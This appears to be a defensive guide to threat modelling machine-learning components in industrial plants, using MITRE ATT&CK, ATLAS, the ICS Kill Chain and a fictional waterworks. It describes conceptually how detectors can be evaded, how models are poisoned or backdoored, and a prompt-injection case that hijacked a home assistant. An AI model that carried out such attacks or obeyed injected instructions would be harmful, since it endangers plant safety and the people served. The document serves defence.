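# Applying MITRE ATT&CK and the SANS ICS Cyber Kill Chain to machine learning in operational technology

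## Operational technology, machine learning and the threat frameworks

Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers and devices that monitor or control physical machinery and processes, such as the pumps in a waterworks, the breakers in a power grid or the furnaces in a steel mill. Plant operators now use machine learning (ML) on OT data to detect faults, predict wear and adjust processes. The models are a new kind of target. An attacker who can alter a model's training data or the live readings it receives may be able to mislead operators or disturb the process without compromising a controller.

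Security teams already describe attacks on plants with two frameworks. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation in the United States, maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of attacker behaviour with a separate part for industrial systems. In 2015 the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, published the ICS Cyber Kill Chain, a model of how an industrial attack unfolds. Both are based on attacks on computers, controllers and networks. MITRE also maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. A threat model for a plant that uses machine learning has to draw on all three.

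### Control systems and safety systems

The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in September 2023, defines OT as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do. This includes heating controls and door locks as well as refineries. An industrial control system (ICS) is the part of OT that runs an industrial process, and it consists of controllers, supervisory servers, operator screens and their networks. NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* opened a revision of the guide in January 2026, so details may change.

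The basic unit of control is the loop. A sensor measures a physical property, a controller compares the measurement with a target value, called the setpoint, and an actuator such as a valve or motor makes the correction. Suppose the setpoint for a tank is three metres of water and the level sensor reports 2.6. The controller opens the inlet valve until the reported level reaches three metres. The controller acts only on the reported level, so if the sensor reads low, the tank may overflow while the loop appears to work normally.

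The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads sensors and drives valves, pumps and motors. Staff follow the process on an operator screen, or human-machine interface (HMI), where they can also change setpoints and control parameters. A historian stores the plant's sensor readings, events and alarms over time, so it is an obvious source of training data. Supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) systems connect scattered sites, such as the pumping stations of a pipeline, to a control centre, while a distributed control system (DCS) coordinates the controllers of a single site.

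Where a process could injure people, many plants add a safety instrumented system, which uses its own sensors, logic and actuators to bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a set threshold. Engineers traditionally kept these systems physically and logically apart from ordinary control, though NIST notes that some newer designs exchange data with the control system. Faults in ordinary control usually show up quickly. *MITRE ATT&CK for Industrial Control Systems* (Alexander, Belisle and Steele, 2020), the design paper for the industrial part of ATT&CK, points out that a fault in a safety system can stay hidden until the plant needs the system. An ML model that raises alarms only for rare faults can also fail unnoticed, because operators expect a working model to stay silent for long periods.

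Security priorities in OT follow from the physical process. Office IT usually puts the confidentiality and integrity of data first. For OT, NIST ranks safety first, then integrity and availability, then confidentiality, and states that "any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable." Many processes run continuously, so staff may have to schedule an outage days or weeks ahead to reboot a malfunctioning component. OT equipment commonly stays in service for 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for IT equipment.

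Assante and Lee (2015) argue in *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain* that manipulation of sensors or of the process is more disturbing in a plant than denial of service, because it can defeat the systems that protect human life or use the process to harm the people who run it. An ML model that keeps working but gives plausible wrong answers is closer to the case they worry about than one that stops working, which is a nuisance that operators can see.

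### Training, inference and drift

On December 3, 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), issued joint guidance titled *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The guidance describes ML systems as learning from data and making predictions or decisions without explicit programming, and distinguishes them from traditional statistical modelling and fixed logic, such as PLC programs, which industry has used for many years. Large language models (LLMs) are ML models that take a prompt in ordinary language and generate a response. AI agents are software that uses AI models to make decisions and start actions on its own.

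A predictive model has a training stage and a deployment stage. In supervised training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to minimise a loss, a measure of how far its predictions are from known answers in the training data. Unsupervised training uses data without such answers, which suits fault detection because a well-run plant has plenty of normal readings and few recorded failures. After deployment, the model computes outputs from new data, a process called inference.

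A model might predict the temperature of a pump motor from the motor's speed and the flow of water. If *y* is the sensor's reading and *ŷ* the prediction, the residual is *r* = *y* − *ŷ*. A simple fault detector raises an alarm when the size of the residual, |*r*|, exceeds a threshold. With a prediction of 61 °C, a reading of 74 °C and a threshold of 8 degrees, the residual is 13 degrees and the alarm sounds. To hide an overheating motor, an attacker has to keep |*r*| from exceeding the threshold, either by falsifying the live readings so that *y* and *ŷ* are close or by corrupting the training so that the model predicts high temperatures as normal.

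The model is only part of what needs protecting. From here on, "ML component" means a trained model together with the data, software and connections needed to train and use it. The inference pipeline is the path from live sensor readings through the model to its output and whatever acts on that output.

Models also go wrong without an attacker. Drift is a loss of accuracy that occurs when live data no longer resemble the training data. CISA and its partners list changes to production processes as one cause. If the plant replaces the pump in the example with one that runs hotter, the old model will produce large residuals on a healthy machine. The usual remedy is retraining the model on newer data.

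A model may become useless if it goes years without retraining, but OT staff have good reason to change software rarely and test each change thoroughly. Each round of retraining also brings in new data from the plant, including any that an intruder has altered. Drift and tampering can both appear as a slow loss of accuracy, so operators used to drift may retrain on corrupted data, believing they are fixing an ordinary fault.

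### Where AI sits in the Purdue levels

Engineers commonly describe plant networks with the Purdue model, which arranges them in levels from field devices at level 0 to business systems at levels 4 and 5. The joint guidance gives examples of AI uses at each level.

| Purdue level | What sits there | Example AI uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Source of data for training models or spotting significant deviations |
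| 1: local controllers | PLCs and remote terminal units, which do similar work at outlying sites | Lightweight pre-trained models for local anomaly detection, load balancing and keeping a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | SCADA, DCS and operator screens | Early signs of equipment anomalies, with alerts to operators |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Historians and manufacturing execution systems | Maintenance predictions from historian data; recommendations to operators |
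| 4 and 5: business networks | Corporate IT and analysis of OT data | LLMs and agents for workflow; anomaly and threat detection across OT and IT data |

CISA and its partners place predictive models mainly at levels 0 to 3 and LLMs at levels 4 and 5, where the LLMs may work on data exported from the plant. The examples mix established uses with potential ones and don't include counts, so they show where models might be used but not what plants actually run.

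ML components tend to span several Purdue levels. A maintenance model at level 3 depends on sensors at level 0 and on every device that relays their readings. A pre-trained model in a level 1 controller came from elsewhere, perhaps a vendor's network, and someone had to move it down through the levels. Purdue diagrams help a security team see these crossings, but the team has to add them to the diagrams.

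The level also does not determine how much harm a wrong output can do. That depends on the output authority, which is whether the output may inform, raise an alarm, change a setpoint or act directly on equipment. A load-balancing model at level 1 may act within the control loop. A recommendation at level 3 goes to a person first, although an operator who has learned to trust the model may carry it out without much checking. The agencies advise against letting AI actively control equipment without a human in the loop, and write that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

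### Attacks on machine-learning models

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025, NIST AI 100-2 E2025) supplies the standard vocabulary for attacks that exploit the statistical nature of ML. It sorts attacks by the stage at which they occur and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. Three classes matter most for a plant.

In evasion, the attacker changes a deployed model's inputs so that it gives a wrong output. In the classic form, the attacker starts from a genuine input *x* and looks for an altered input *x′* that is close to *x* by some distance measure but leads the model to an output of the attacker's choosing. An attacker could evade the pump detector by falsifying temperature readings to keep the residual below its threshold.

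Poisoning happens before deployment or during retraining. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or modifies part of the training data. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the model and its parameters. This can happen through a supplier, if malicious code enters the model before the plant receives it. Poisoning may make the model perform badly on everything or only on a few chosen cases. A poisoned model with a backdoor behaves normally until a particular pattern appears in its input. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training data and live inputs. Protecting either one therefore makes a backdoor attack harder.

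In model extraction, the attacker tries to obtain information about the model itself, such as its architecture or parameters. Being able to submit inputs and see the outputs, known as query access, can be enough. Assante and Lee stress that an attacker needs intimate knowledge of a process to cause predictable physical effects, and a model trained on that process holds some of that knowledge. Extraction can therefore matter to a plant even if the plant's priorities make the other two attacks look more serious. CISA and its partners raise a related concern that short-lived measurements, such as pressures and flow rates, may persist in statistical form inside a model long after the plant would otherwise have discarded them. An attacker could also use a stolen model to rehearse an evasion offline.

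Which attacks are feasible depends on how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the ML system, including its training data and architecture, a black-box attacker has little or none, and a gray-box attacker falls in between. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical and treat white-box attacks mainly as a way to test against the worst case. Plants should be careful about relying on that ranking, because an intruder who has spent months on the network may have read the historian and perhaps copied the model file. That intruder would have much of the knowledge a white-box attack assumes.

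AI systems still need ordinary security. Many are open both to attacks on the model and to conventional attacks on the computers that host it. Vassilev and colleagues leave the conventional attacks to existing cybersecurity taxonomies. An intruder who steals a password, reaches the historian and then alters training data has used both kinds of attack, so a threat model that covers only one kind is incomplete.

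Attacks on a plant's AI are also distinct from attacks that use AI as a tool. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October list a new ATT&CK campaign on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure, and the joint guidance predicts more AI-enabled attacks on IT and OT. In such cases the AI belongs to the attacker, and the victim may have no ML. The subject here is attacks on the plant's own models, whether or not the attacker uses AI. The term "AI-enabled" can describe either the attack or the target, depending on the document.

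### Threat modelling and the frameworks

Threat modelling is a structured way of working out what could be attacked in a system, by whom, how and with what result, so that a team can decide which defences to build first. Frameworks save the team from having to think up possible attacks from scratch and give engineers and security staff common names for them.

Alexander and colleagues sort sources on attacks by level of detail. Models of the whole attack, including the ICS Cyber Kill Chain, are the least detailed, ATT&CK is in the middle, and databases of individual software vulnerabilities are the most detailed. Alexander and colleagues also suggest taking past equipment failures and operating errors and asking what an attacker would have to do to cause the same result. This method suits plants, where public reports of attacks are scarce. A team could do the same for ML components using records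 of false alarms and past drift.

Assante and Lee adapted the ICS Cyber Kill Chain from a 2011 model by three Lockheed Martin analysts. Their model has two stages. In the first, the attacker breaks in and gathers information, much as in espionage. In the second, the attacker uses that information to develop, test and deliver an attack on the industrial process. Assante and Lee see the length of this sequence as an advantage for defenders, because each added step is another chance to notice the intruder.

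MITRE (2026) describes ATT&CK as a knowledge base of adversary behaviour "grounded in real-world observations." A tactic is the attacker's immediate goal, a technique is a way of reaching it, and a procedure is how a particular attacker or piece of malware carried out the technique. For example, Industroyer, malware built to attack electricity grids, sent commands directly to substation switches and circuit breakers. This procedure is an instance of the technique Unauthorized Command Message, which falls under the tactic Impair Process Control. MITRE publishes the tactics and techniques as matrices, with one column for each tactic. The Enterprise matrix covers conventional IT.

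ATT&CK for ICS is the matrix for industrial control systems. Its main focus is Purdue levels 0 to 2, where attackers usually have to act to cause a physical effect. MITRE lists twelve tactics:

| Tactic | The attacker's goal |
|---|---|
| Initial Access | Get into the ICS environment |
| Execution | Run code, or manipulate functions, parameters and data without authorisation |
| Persistence | Keep a foothold |
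| Privilege Escalation | Gain higher-level permissions |
| Evasion | Avoid security defences |
| Discovery | Find information that identifies targets |
| Lateral Movement | Move through the environment |
| Collection | Gather data and knowledge about the process |
| Command and Control | Communicate with and direct compromised systems |
| Inhibit Response Function | Keep safety, protection and operator functions from responding to a hazard |
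| Impair Process Control | Manipulate, disable or damage physical control |
| Impact | Manipulate, interrupt or destroy systems, data and their surroundings |

The industrial matrix introduced two tactics that had no equivalent in the Enterprise matrix, Inhibit Response Function and Impair Process Control. The ATT&CK tactic Evasion means avoiding security defences of any kind, whereas evasion in the NIST vocabulary means changing a model's inputs. From here on, "Evasion" with a capital letter refers to the tactic.

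As of mid-November 2026, the current release is ATT&CK v20, published on October 13, with one data update, v20.1. According to MITRE, its ICS matrix has 78 techniques, 26 sub-techniques (narrower versions of a technique) and 18 assets. An asset is a class of equipment defined by its function, such as a historian or an operator screen, regardless of its hardware or operating system. The Enterprise matrix has 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques. The ICS matrix is still changing, so a threat model should record the version it uses. Version 18 added DCS controllers, firewalls and switches as assets, as Industrial Cyber reported in *MITRE launches ATT&CK v18, expands ICS framework with new Asset objects*, and v19 introduced the ICS matrix's first sub-techniques in April 2026.

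MITRE ATLAS has the same layout as ATT&CK and covers attacks on AI-enabled systems. According to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*, a training company's reference page, the May 2026 release has 16 tactics and roughly 101 techniques. Two of the tactics, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, have no counterpart in ATT&CK. AI Model Access covers the ways an attacker can reach a model, and AI Attack Staging covers preparations such as crafting adversarial inputs or training a substitute model. MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly, and *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports expanded coverage of agents and language models. The expanded coverage helps more at Purdue levels 4 and 5 than with the predictive models nearer the process.

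The joint guidance advises security teams to add ATLAS when they map attacker behaviour, and its example pairs ATLAS with the Enterprise matrix. The guidance does not mention the ICS matrix, which is where ATT&CK describes physical effects. A plant that followed only the example could map an intruder's path from the office network to a poisoned model, but would have no entry for what the model's output did to the pumps.

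## Listing the machine-learning components and their data flows

Threat modeling starts with an inventory because a team cannot model threats to an ML component it doesn't know about. The joint AI guidance from CISA and its partners recommends that operators list their AI components "as well as other components reliant on the AI." For example, a chlorine pump belongs on the list if a model sets its rate, even though the pump itself contains no AI.

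A plant that already has an equipment list can extend it to cover machine learning. CISA's *Foundations for OT Cybersecurity* (2025) explains how to inventory OT equipment and suggests a way to classify it in water and wastewater plants. CISA developed its classifications for water, electricity, and oil and gas in eight working sessions with about 14 organisations, and does not present them as authoritative. These lists cover hardware, as does the asset inventory MITRE describes in ATT&CK for ICS, which records the devices on a network with the manufacturer and product model of each. An ML inventory also has to cover files, datasets and services, which staff can copy or replace without changing anything on the equipment list.

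### The example plant

The worked examples from here on use a fictional plant that supplies drinking water to a town. The plant filters river water, disinfects it with chlorine and stores it in two tanks. One PLC runs the filters and pumps, and another runs the chlorine dosing. A data gateway collects readings from both PLCs and passes them to a historian and a SCADA server. The SCADA server also sends setpoints to the PLCs. A firewall separates all this equipment from the business network. A safety instrumented system stops the dosing pump if the chlorine in the treated water exceeds a fixed limit.

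The plant has three ML components. The anomaly detector watches tank levels and flows. If water enters a tank at rate *F*₁ and leaves at rate *F*₂, and the tank has floor area *A*, the level should change over a time Δ*t* by

Δ*h* = (*F*₁ − *F*₂) × Δ*t* / *A*

With 300 cubic metres an hour coming in, 240 going out and a floor area of 200 square metres, the level should rise by 5 cm in ten minutes. If the sensor reports a rise of 20 cm, the residual is 15 cm. Flow meter errors vary with the flow, so the plant uses a model trained on past readings instead of the formula alone.

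The dosing model estimates how much chlorine the water needs from its flow, temperature and cloudiness, and from the chlorine level after treatment. In advisory mode the model recommends a setpoint, and an operator decides whether to enter it. In automatic mode it writes the setpoint through the SCADA server. The dosing PLC accepts only setpoints from 1 to 3 milligrams per litre. The vendor trains this model in its own cloud on data from the plant's historian.

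Staff on the business network also use a language-model assistant to ask about past alarms and repairs. The assistant reads exported event logs and maintenance tickets. An outside provider runs the language model in the cloud. The assistant cannot send commands to the plant.

| Component | Purdue level | Data sources | Output authority | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detector | Runs at 3; alarms appear at 2 | Live tank levels and flows; historian data for training | Raise an alarm | Fixed high and low alarms from separate float switches |
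| Dosing model | Runs at 3; writes through 2 to a PLC at 1 | Live flow and water quality; historian data for training | Inform (advisory mode) or change a setpoint (automatic mode) | PLC doses in proportion to flow, at a ratio the operator sets |
| Assistant | 4, with the language model in a provider's cloud | Exported event logs; maintenance tickets | Inform | Staff read the logs and tickets themselves |

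Output authority depends on permissions as well as the mode an operator has selected. If the dosing model's account can write setpoints, its authority should be listed as "change a setpoint" even while the model runs in advisory mode, because an intruder who takes over the account could write them too. The same entry should include the PLC's limits, which rule out an extreme dose but still allow 1 milligram per litre, which may be too little when the river is dirty. CISA and its partners warn that a problem in AI that directly influences control can escalate before operators notice it.

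The guidance also calls for a fallback to conventional automation or manual control, with set thresholds for switching to it. A fallback that relies on the same sensors as the model helps if the model crashes, but not if an attacker falsifies the readings. The float switches give the detector an independent fallback. The dosing model has a weaker one, because dosing in proportion to flow still depends on the flow meter that feeds the model. Staff also need to practice any fallback that depends on them, and the agencies warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills to run equipment without it.

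### From sensor to setpoint and back

The dosing model has the longest data flow of the three. The table lists each step in that flow, from the sensors to the setpoint, along with its host asset, which is the ATT&CK for ICS asset that stores or runs that part.

| Step | Host asset | Who can write to it | Boundary crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sensors | Field I/O | Technicians who calibrate them; anyone with physical access | None |
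| 2. PLCs and gateway | PLC; data gateway | Control engineers; the gateway vendor's support staff | Level 0 to levels 1 and 2 |
| 3. Historian | Data historian | The gateway's account; historian administrators | Level 2 to level 3 |
| 4. Training set | Application server | The export job; the data engineer who cleans the records | None |
| 5. Training environment | None (vendor's cloud) | Vendor staff; cloud administrators; suppliers of training software | Plant firewall, business network and internet |
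| 6. Model store | None (vendor's cloud) | Vendor staff who release new versions | None |
| 7. Deployed model | Application server | The engineer who installs updates; server administrators | Internet, business network and plant firewall, inbound |
| 8. Output | Control server; PLC | The model's account; operators; SCADA administrators | Level 3 to level 2, then level 1 |
| 9. Retraining | As in steps 3 to 7 | Everyone above | As in steps 4 to 7 |

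Some of these steps change the data even when no one has tampered with it. According to MITRE's *Data Gateway* (2023), gateways may translate between protocols, combine data from different devices into one format or mirror a data stream to a second destination. A conversion error in the gateway would reach both the historian and the live model. Cleaning also changes the data. When the data engineer deletes a week of odd readings as a sensor fault, the deletion affects what the model treats as normal. The inventory should record the cleaning rules and who can edit them.

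Influence over the data accumulates along the path. A technician who calibrates a sensor may have no account on the historian, but a wrong calibration still changes the values the historian stores. If *W*ᵢ is the set of people and accounts that can write at step *i*, then everyone in the combined set

*W*₁ ∪ *W*₂ ∪ … ∪ *W*ₙ

can influence what arrives at step *n*. A list of accounts on the application server would therefore leave out most of the people who can affect the dosing model.

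Training data leave through the plant firewall, and some weeks later a model file comes back through it. One-way transfer equipment can protect the outbound transfer, but the plant needs another way to check the incoming file.

Retraining turns the data path into a loop. The model's setpoints change the chlorine level in the water, the sensors measure that level, and the historian stores both the setpoints and the measurements. If the vendor trains the next version to imitate past doses, the training examples will include any poor doses. CISA and its partners recommend logging AI activity under an identity distinct from those of people and ordinary machines. With such logs, the data engineer could separate the doses that operators chose from those that the model set, and decide which belong in the next training set.

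The plant trains and runs the anomaly detector on the application server, so its training data and model file stay at level 3. The assistant's provider supplies a finished language model, and the plant adds only the text that the assistant reads. Anyone who can file a maintenance ticket, including an outside contractor, can add to that text.

### Host assets in ATT&CK for ICS

MITRE links attack techniques to host assets, so a team that has identified an application server can look up the techniques that apply to application servers. MITRE's *Assets* treats a device's software as part of the asset, along with its hardware and architecture.

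Older copies of the asset list have 14 of the current 18 assets and omit the DCS controller, programmable automation controller (PAC), firewall and switch. MITRE says the v20 release corrected existing asset entries and added no new ones. None of the 18 descriptions mentions a trained model, a training set or an inference service.

| Assets | Closest wording in MITRE's descriptions | Role in the example plant's ML |
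|---|---|---|
| Application server | Data analytics and reporting | Runs the detector and the dosing model; holds training sets |
| Data historian | Tools that support analysis of stored data | Supplies training records |
| Data gateway | Collecting and combining data | Carries live readings |
| Control server | Communication with controllers | Passes on dosing setpoints |
| PLC, PAC, DCS controller, remote terminal unit, intelligent electronic device, safety controller | Programs, logic and control algorithms; vision applications for the PAC | The dosing PLC applies setpoints; any controller might contain a vendor's model |
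| Human-machine interface, workstation | Monitoring, configuration and diagnostics | Show alarms and recommendations; may hold exported data |
| Field I/O | Readings from sensors | Source of all process data |
| Firewall, router, switch, jump host, VPN server | Network traffic and remote sessions | Carry data, model files and vendor access |

MITRE's *Application Server* (2023) comes closest to describing an ML component, with "data analytics and reporting" among its example functions. The page also lists eight related assets, which are narrower types of equipment such as file, database and telemetry servers, but none is specific to ML. MITRE's *Programmable Automation Controller (PAC)* (2025) mentions vision applications, which may well use ML, but describes the device as running conventional control programs.

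If the equipment list has only one entry for the example plant's application server, it doesn't distinguish the server's detector, which can raise alarms, from its dosing model, which can change the water. The list also wouldn't change if someone replaced the dosing model's file, because the server's hardware, operating system and network address would stay the same. The host entry may be enough for ordinary intrusions. For example, an attacker steals a password to the server in the same way whether it runs a model or prints reports.

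The team may also miss techniques. MITRE's *Data from Information Repositories* (2020) describes attackers collecting information from data and document stores, and lists only the control server and the data historian as targets. Two years of readings in the historian fall under this technique. Once the export job copies them to the application server as a training set, a lookup by host asset does not return the technique for the copy, although the data are just as useful to a thief.

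The team can fix this with sub-entries, without altering MITRE's list. It keeps the official identifier for the machine, such as A0008 for an application server, and gives each ML part a local identifier in a separate field. The training set's entry might be "ML-DOSE-DATA, host A0008, also check A0006", where A0006 is the data historian. The "also check" field restores the missing technique. Software that reads only the official field will still work. The team should not invent an identifier such as A0019, because MITRE may assign it to something else.

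Each sub-entry also needs a version, an owner, a list of who can write to the part, and links to the parts before and after it in the data flow. Entries for models should also include output authority and fallback. The team can limit this detail to parts that feed a deployed model or contain a copy of one, because recording it for every spreadsheet in the plant would be excessive.

MITRE's own work offers precedents. The sub-techniques added to the ICS matrix in v19 sit beneath parent techniques in much the same way. The experimental *Data Acquisition Agent* page in D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defences, describes a piece of software and links to the data gateway in ATT&CK as a related asset. The *Reference Architecture* from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research centre that MITRE runs with industry, combines 21 OT and IT assets and maps each to the ICS assets, the Enterprise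 platforms or both. It has no ML entries either, but it includes cloud services, which the ICS list lacks. A team can use the same approach for the dosing model's training environment and the assistant by linking them to cloud platforms in the Enterprise matrix.

### What an inventory can miss

CISA and its partners report that some OT devices now have built-in AI, which may need an internet connection to work. Suppose the plant replaces a pump's motor drive with one that predicts its own wear and reports to the manufacturer over a cellular link. The equipment list would show a new drive, but probably not the model or the link. MITRE lists such hardware under data gateways as "Industrial Edge" devices, which may communicate outside the normal network path. Some only send data out, while others also give outside parties access. A team that traces data flows from the firewall's rules alone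 will miss any device whose traffic bypasses the firewall.

Historian data also tend to be copied. MITRE's *Data Historian* (2023) describes a hierarchy in which lower-level historians pass data up to a plant-wide one, and notes that many vendors' products can transfer data to the business network. Engineers may also make informal copies, such as a spreadsheet for a report or a test database that nobody deletes. If a training job reads one of these, an intruder can alter the training data without touching the historian or leaving a trace in its logs. Even read-only access to a copy can help an attacker, since the joint guidance warns that centralised operational data can support a more targeted attack on the process. The most reliable way to find the copies used for training is to start with each training job, record the exact file or query it reads, and compare a sample with the original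 historian records.

Connections between models are easy to overlook because each model may look harmless by itself. Suppose the dosing model replaces any flow reading that the anomaly detector flags with the last accepted value. The detector was meant only to raise alarms, but a false alarm can now change the chlorine dose. The inventory should list the dosing model as reliant on the detector and raise the detector's output authority to match. An operator can also create a connection by copying the assistant's explanation of a fault into a maintenance ticket, which the assistant might later treat as independent confirmation.

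The vendor trains the dosing model in the cloud, so the plant's operator cannot see who has access to the training environment or whether the vendor mixes in other customers' data. CISA and its partners advise operators to find out where their training data are stored and how vendors access and use them, especially from offshore. They add that a foreign vendor may have to obey its own government's directions, even against the plant's interests. The operator should mark these fields as unknown in the inventory until the vendor answers.

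### Information from vendors

The joint guidance recommends putting such questions into contracts. Vendors should explicitly describe the AI features in their products, explain where the models come from and where they run, and provide a software bill of materials (SBOM), a structured list of the software's components. A data-usage policy should state whether the vendor may train on the plant's data and where those data may be stored. The agencies also suggest asking whether the product can work on site without a continuous internet connection. They suggest that the operator keep control over AI features and be able to disable them under agreed conditions.

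They also want vendors to disclose any indication that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. Ordinary vulnerability notices might not cover this, because a model can recommend a bad dose without any flaw in its code.

In December 2025, the guidance treated the minimum contents of an SBOM as identical for AI and all other software. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) has since published extra minimum elements for AI, covering the SBOM document itself, the system as a whole, models, datasets, infrastructure, security properties and performance. These voluntary elements supplement the general ones, which government agencies updated in July with CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026).

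For the dosing model, the most useful entries for the plant would be those on the model's version and lineage, the origin of its training data, and the flow of data between the system's components and outside services. The entries also include hashes for models and datasets. A hash is a short value computed from a file's contents, and it should change if the file does. If the plant hashes the model it receives and the result matches the value in a genuine SBOM, the file has not changed since the vendor hashed it. A match does not show whether the model was poisoned earlier, because a vendor can correctly hash a poisoned model. Some entries may also be blank. The working group tells an SBOM's author to mark the hash as unknown if the author has no access to the model file, which could easily happen when an equipment maker buys a model from another company.

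The elements do not include output authority. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group considered adding an AI system's level of autonomy, and recognised that it could help in judging the damage from a compromise, but decided against a separate entry. It noted that different jurisdictions may deal with autonomy in other ways, including through safety requirements. The omission makes little difference to the example plant, because the dosing model's authority depends on the permissions the plant gives it, which the vendor may not know.

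The plant trains the anomaly detector itself, so no vendor will supply an SBOM for it. Each time the plant trains or retrains the model, its data engineer has to record the historian query, the dates the query covers, the cleaning rules, the training software and the hash of the finished model file.

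## Combining the ATT&CK matrices with MITRE ATLAS

An inventory shows a security team which parts of its ML an attacker could reach. To work out what the attacker might do there, the team compares each entry with the techniques in the ATT&CK Enterprise matrix, ATT&CK for ICS and ATLAS. The three catalogues differ in scope and in the evidence they require, and they sometimes use the same name for different tactics.

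### What each catalogue covers

The Enterprise matrix covers intruder techniques against conventional IT. Alexander and colleagues place it loosely at Purdue levels 4 to 2, because many control applications run on Windows or Linux. They place the ICS matrix at levels 0 to 2, with some supervisory functions at level 3. At the example plant, stealing an engineer's password on the business network is an Enterprise technique, and sending a false setpoint to the dosing PLC is an ICS technique. The application server that runs the anomaly detector and the dosing model is at level 3, where either matrix may apply.

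ATLAS covers attacks on AI systems at any level. The July 2026 data release of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) links 14 of its 16 tactics to the Enterprise matrix and none to the ICS matrix. MITRE labels each technique with the platforms it applies to, such as Predictive AI, Generative AI and Agentic AI. The team can start with the techniques labeled Predictive AI for the detector and the dosing model, and those labeled Generative AI for the assistant.

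Parts of ATLAS apply well to industrial plants. Its tactic AI Model Access includes "access to the physical environment where data is collected". By that definition, a contractor who can touch a chlorine sensor already has some access to the dosing model. The case studies are less helpful. None of the first 17 involves an industrial plant, and neither do any of the 25 numbered 0042 to 0066, which MITRE added between December 2025 and July 2026. The closest is a 2025 exercise in which researchers at the security company SafeBreach hid instructions in calendar invitations and got Google's Gemini assistant to control lights, windows and boilers in a connected home.

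Tactics with similar names can differ in meaning:

| Tactic | Enterprise | ICS | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Gather data, mainly to steal them | Learn enough about the process to disrupt it | Gather models, datasets and related information |
| Evasion or Defense Evasion | Avoid defences; now two tactics, Stealth and Defense Impairment | Avoid security defences | Avoid detection by AI-enabled security software |
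| Impact | Disrupt or destroy IT systems and data | Manipulate, interrupt or destroy systems, data and their surroundings | Manipulate, interrupt, destroy or erode confidence in AI systems and data |

A working catalogue should name the matrix along with the tactic, as in "ICS Collection". An intruder who copies historian records to learn how the filters work is performing ICS Collection. If the intruder also wants the records to train a substitute for the dosing model, ATLAS Collection applies too.

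The Impact tactic matters most for a plant. Its ATLAS definition mentions business processes but not physical ones, so an analyst needs both an ATLAS entry and an ICS entry to describe a wrong chlorine dose caused by a corrupted model. The example from CISA and its partners pairs ATLAS only with the Enterprise matrix, so plants that follow it should add the ICS matrix. The agencies acknowledge that current international AI standards are mostly designed for IT.

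### How MITRE extended ATT&CK to control systems

MITRE has faced a similar gap before. After attackers disrupted parts of Ukraine's power grid in 2015 and 2016, its researchers examined how well the Enterprise matrix covered attacks on control systems. Alexander and colleagues report that it covered the early stages. For example, Industroyer used the Enterprise techniques Remote System Discovery and Network Service Scanning to find relevant computers, but the matrix had no equivalent for the commands it sent to circuit breakers.

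MITRE left the IT techniques in the Enterprise matrix and built the ICS matrix mainly around behaviour that the Enterprise matrix could not represent. MITRE made three major attempts at defining the ICS tactics. The first set included Disruption and Destruction, the second replaced them with Compromise Integrity and Physical Impact, and the third introduced Inhibit Response Function and Impair Process Control. MITRE gave 103 people from 36 organisations access to the matrix for review before releasing it publicly.

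A team can extend its own catalogue to ML in the same way, by describing as much of an attack as possible with existing entries and adding new ones only for the rest. It should need to add less than MITRE did, because ATLAS already describes many attacks on models.

MITRE left Shamoon out of the ICS matrix because the malware, found in the business systems of the oil and gas sector, had not affected control systems. By that standard, stealing text from the example plant's assistant belongs under Enterprise or ATLAS unless the theft later affects the process.

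### Rules of admission

ATT&CK's reputation for recording only observed attacks is slightly too strict. In the 2020 design paper, Alexander and colleagues describe four categories of evidence for a technique:

- **Reported:** public sources describe its use in real attacks.
- **Reported, non-public:** private sources describe its use, and public sources show that the technique exists.
- **Underreported:** attackers are probably using it, but the evidence is circumstantial or too sensitive to share.
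- **Unreported:** nobody has reported its use, although red teams (security staff who imitate attackers) may use published research on it.

MITRE judges underreported techniques by the credibility of the source, and unreported ones by their usefulness and the likelihood that attackers will adopt them. The design paper's example of acceptable research is PLC-Blaster, a worm that spreads between PLCs. No one had seen the worm in a real attack when the paper came out.

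ATLAS accepts laboratory evidence more readily than ATT&CK does, and gives each technique a maturity label, which MITRE introduced in September 2025. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" means it has worked in a red-team exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and "realized" means a threat actor has used it in a real incident.

| Evidence | ATT&CK for ICS | ATLAS label |
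|---|---|---|
| Public report of use in a real attack | Eligible | Realized |
| Private report of use in a real attack | Eligible if public sources show that the technique exists | No separate label |
| Exercise on a realistic system | Eligible at MITRE's discretion | Demonstrated |
| Research result | Eligible at MITRE's discretion | Feasible |

An ATLAS maturity label describes a technique in general and is weak evidence of how likely the technique is in a waterworks. Attackers may have used a "realized" technique only against chatbots. A sub-technique can also have a different label from its parent. For example, MITRE marks Acquire Public AI Artifacts as realized but its sub-technique for datasets as demonstrated. The team should copy the ATLAS label into one field and record any evidence from industrial plants in another.

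Search results also depend on MITRE's rules for linking techniques to assets. According to the design paper, MITRE links an ICS technique to an asset class if someone has documented its use there, or if the class shares a function or platform with another class already linked to that technique. A technique may be missing from the application server's list only because nobody has reported its use on an application server.

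### A decision rule for each threat

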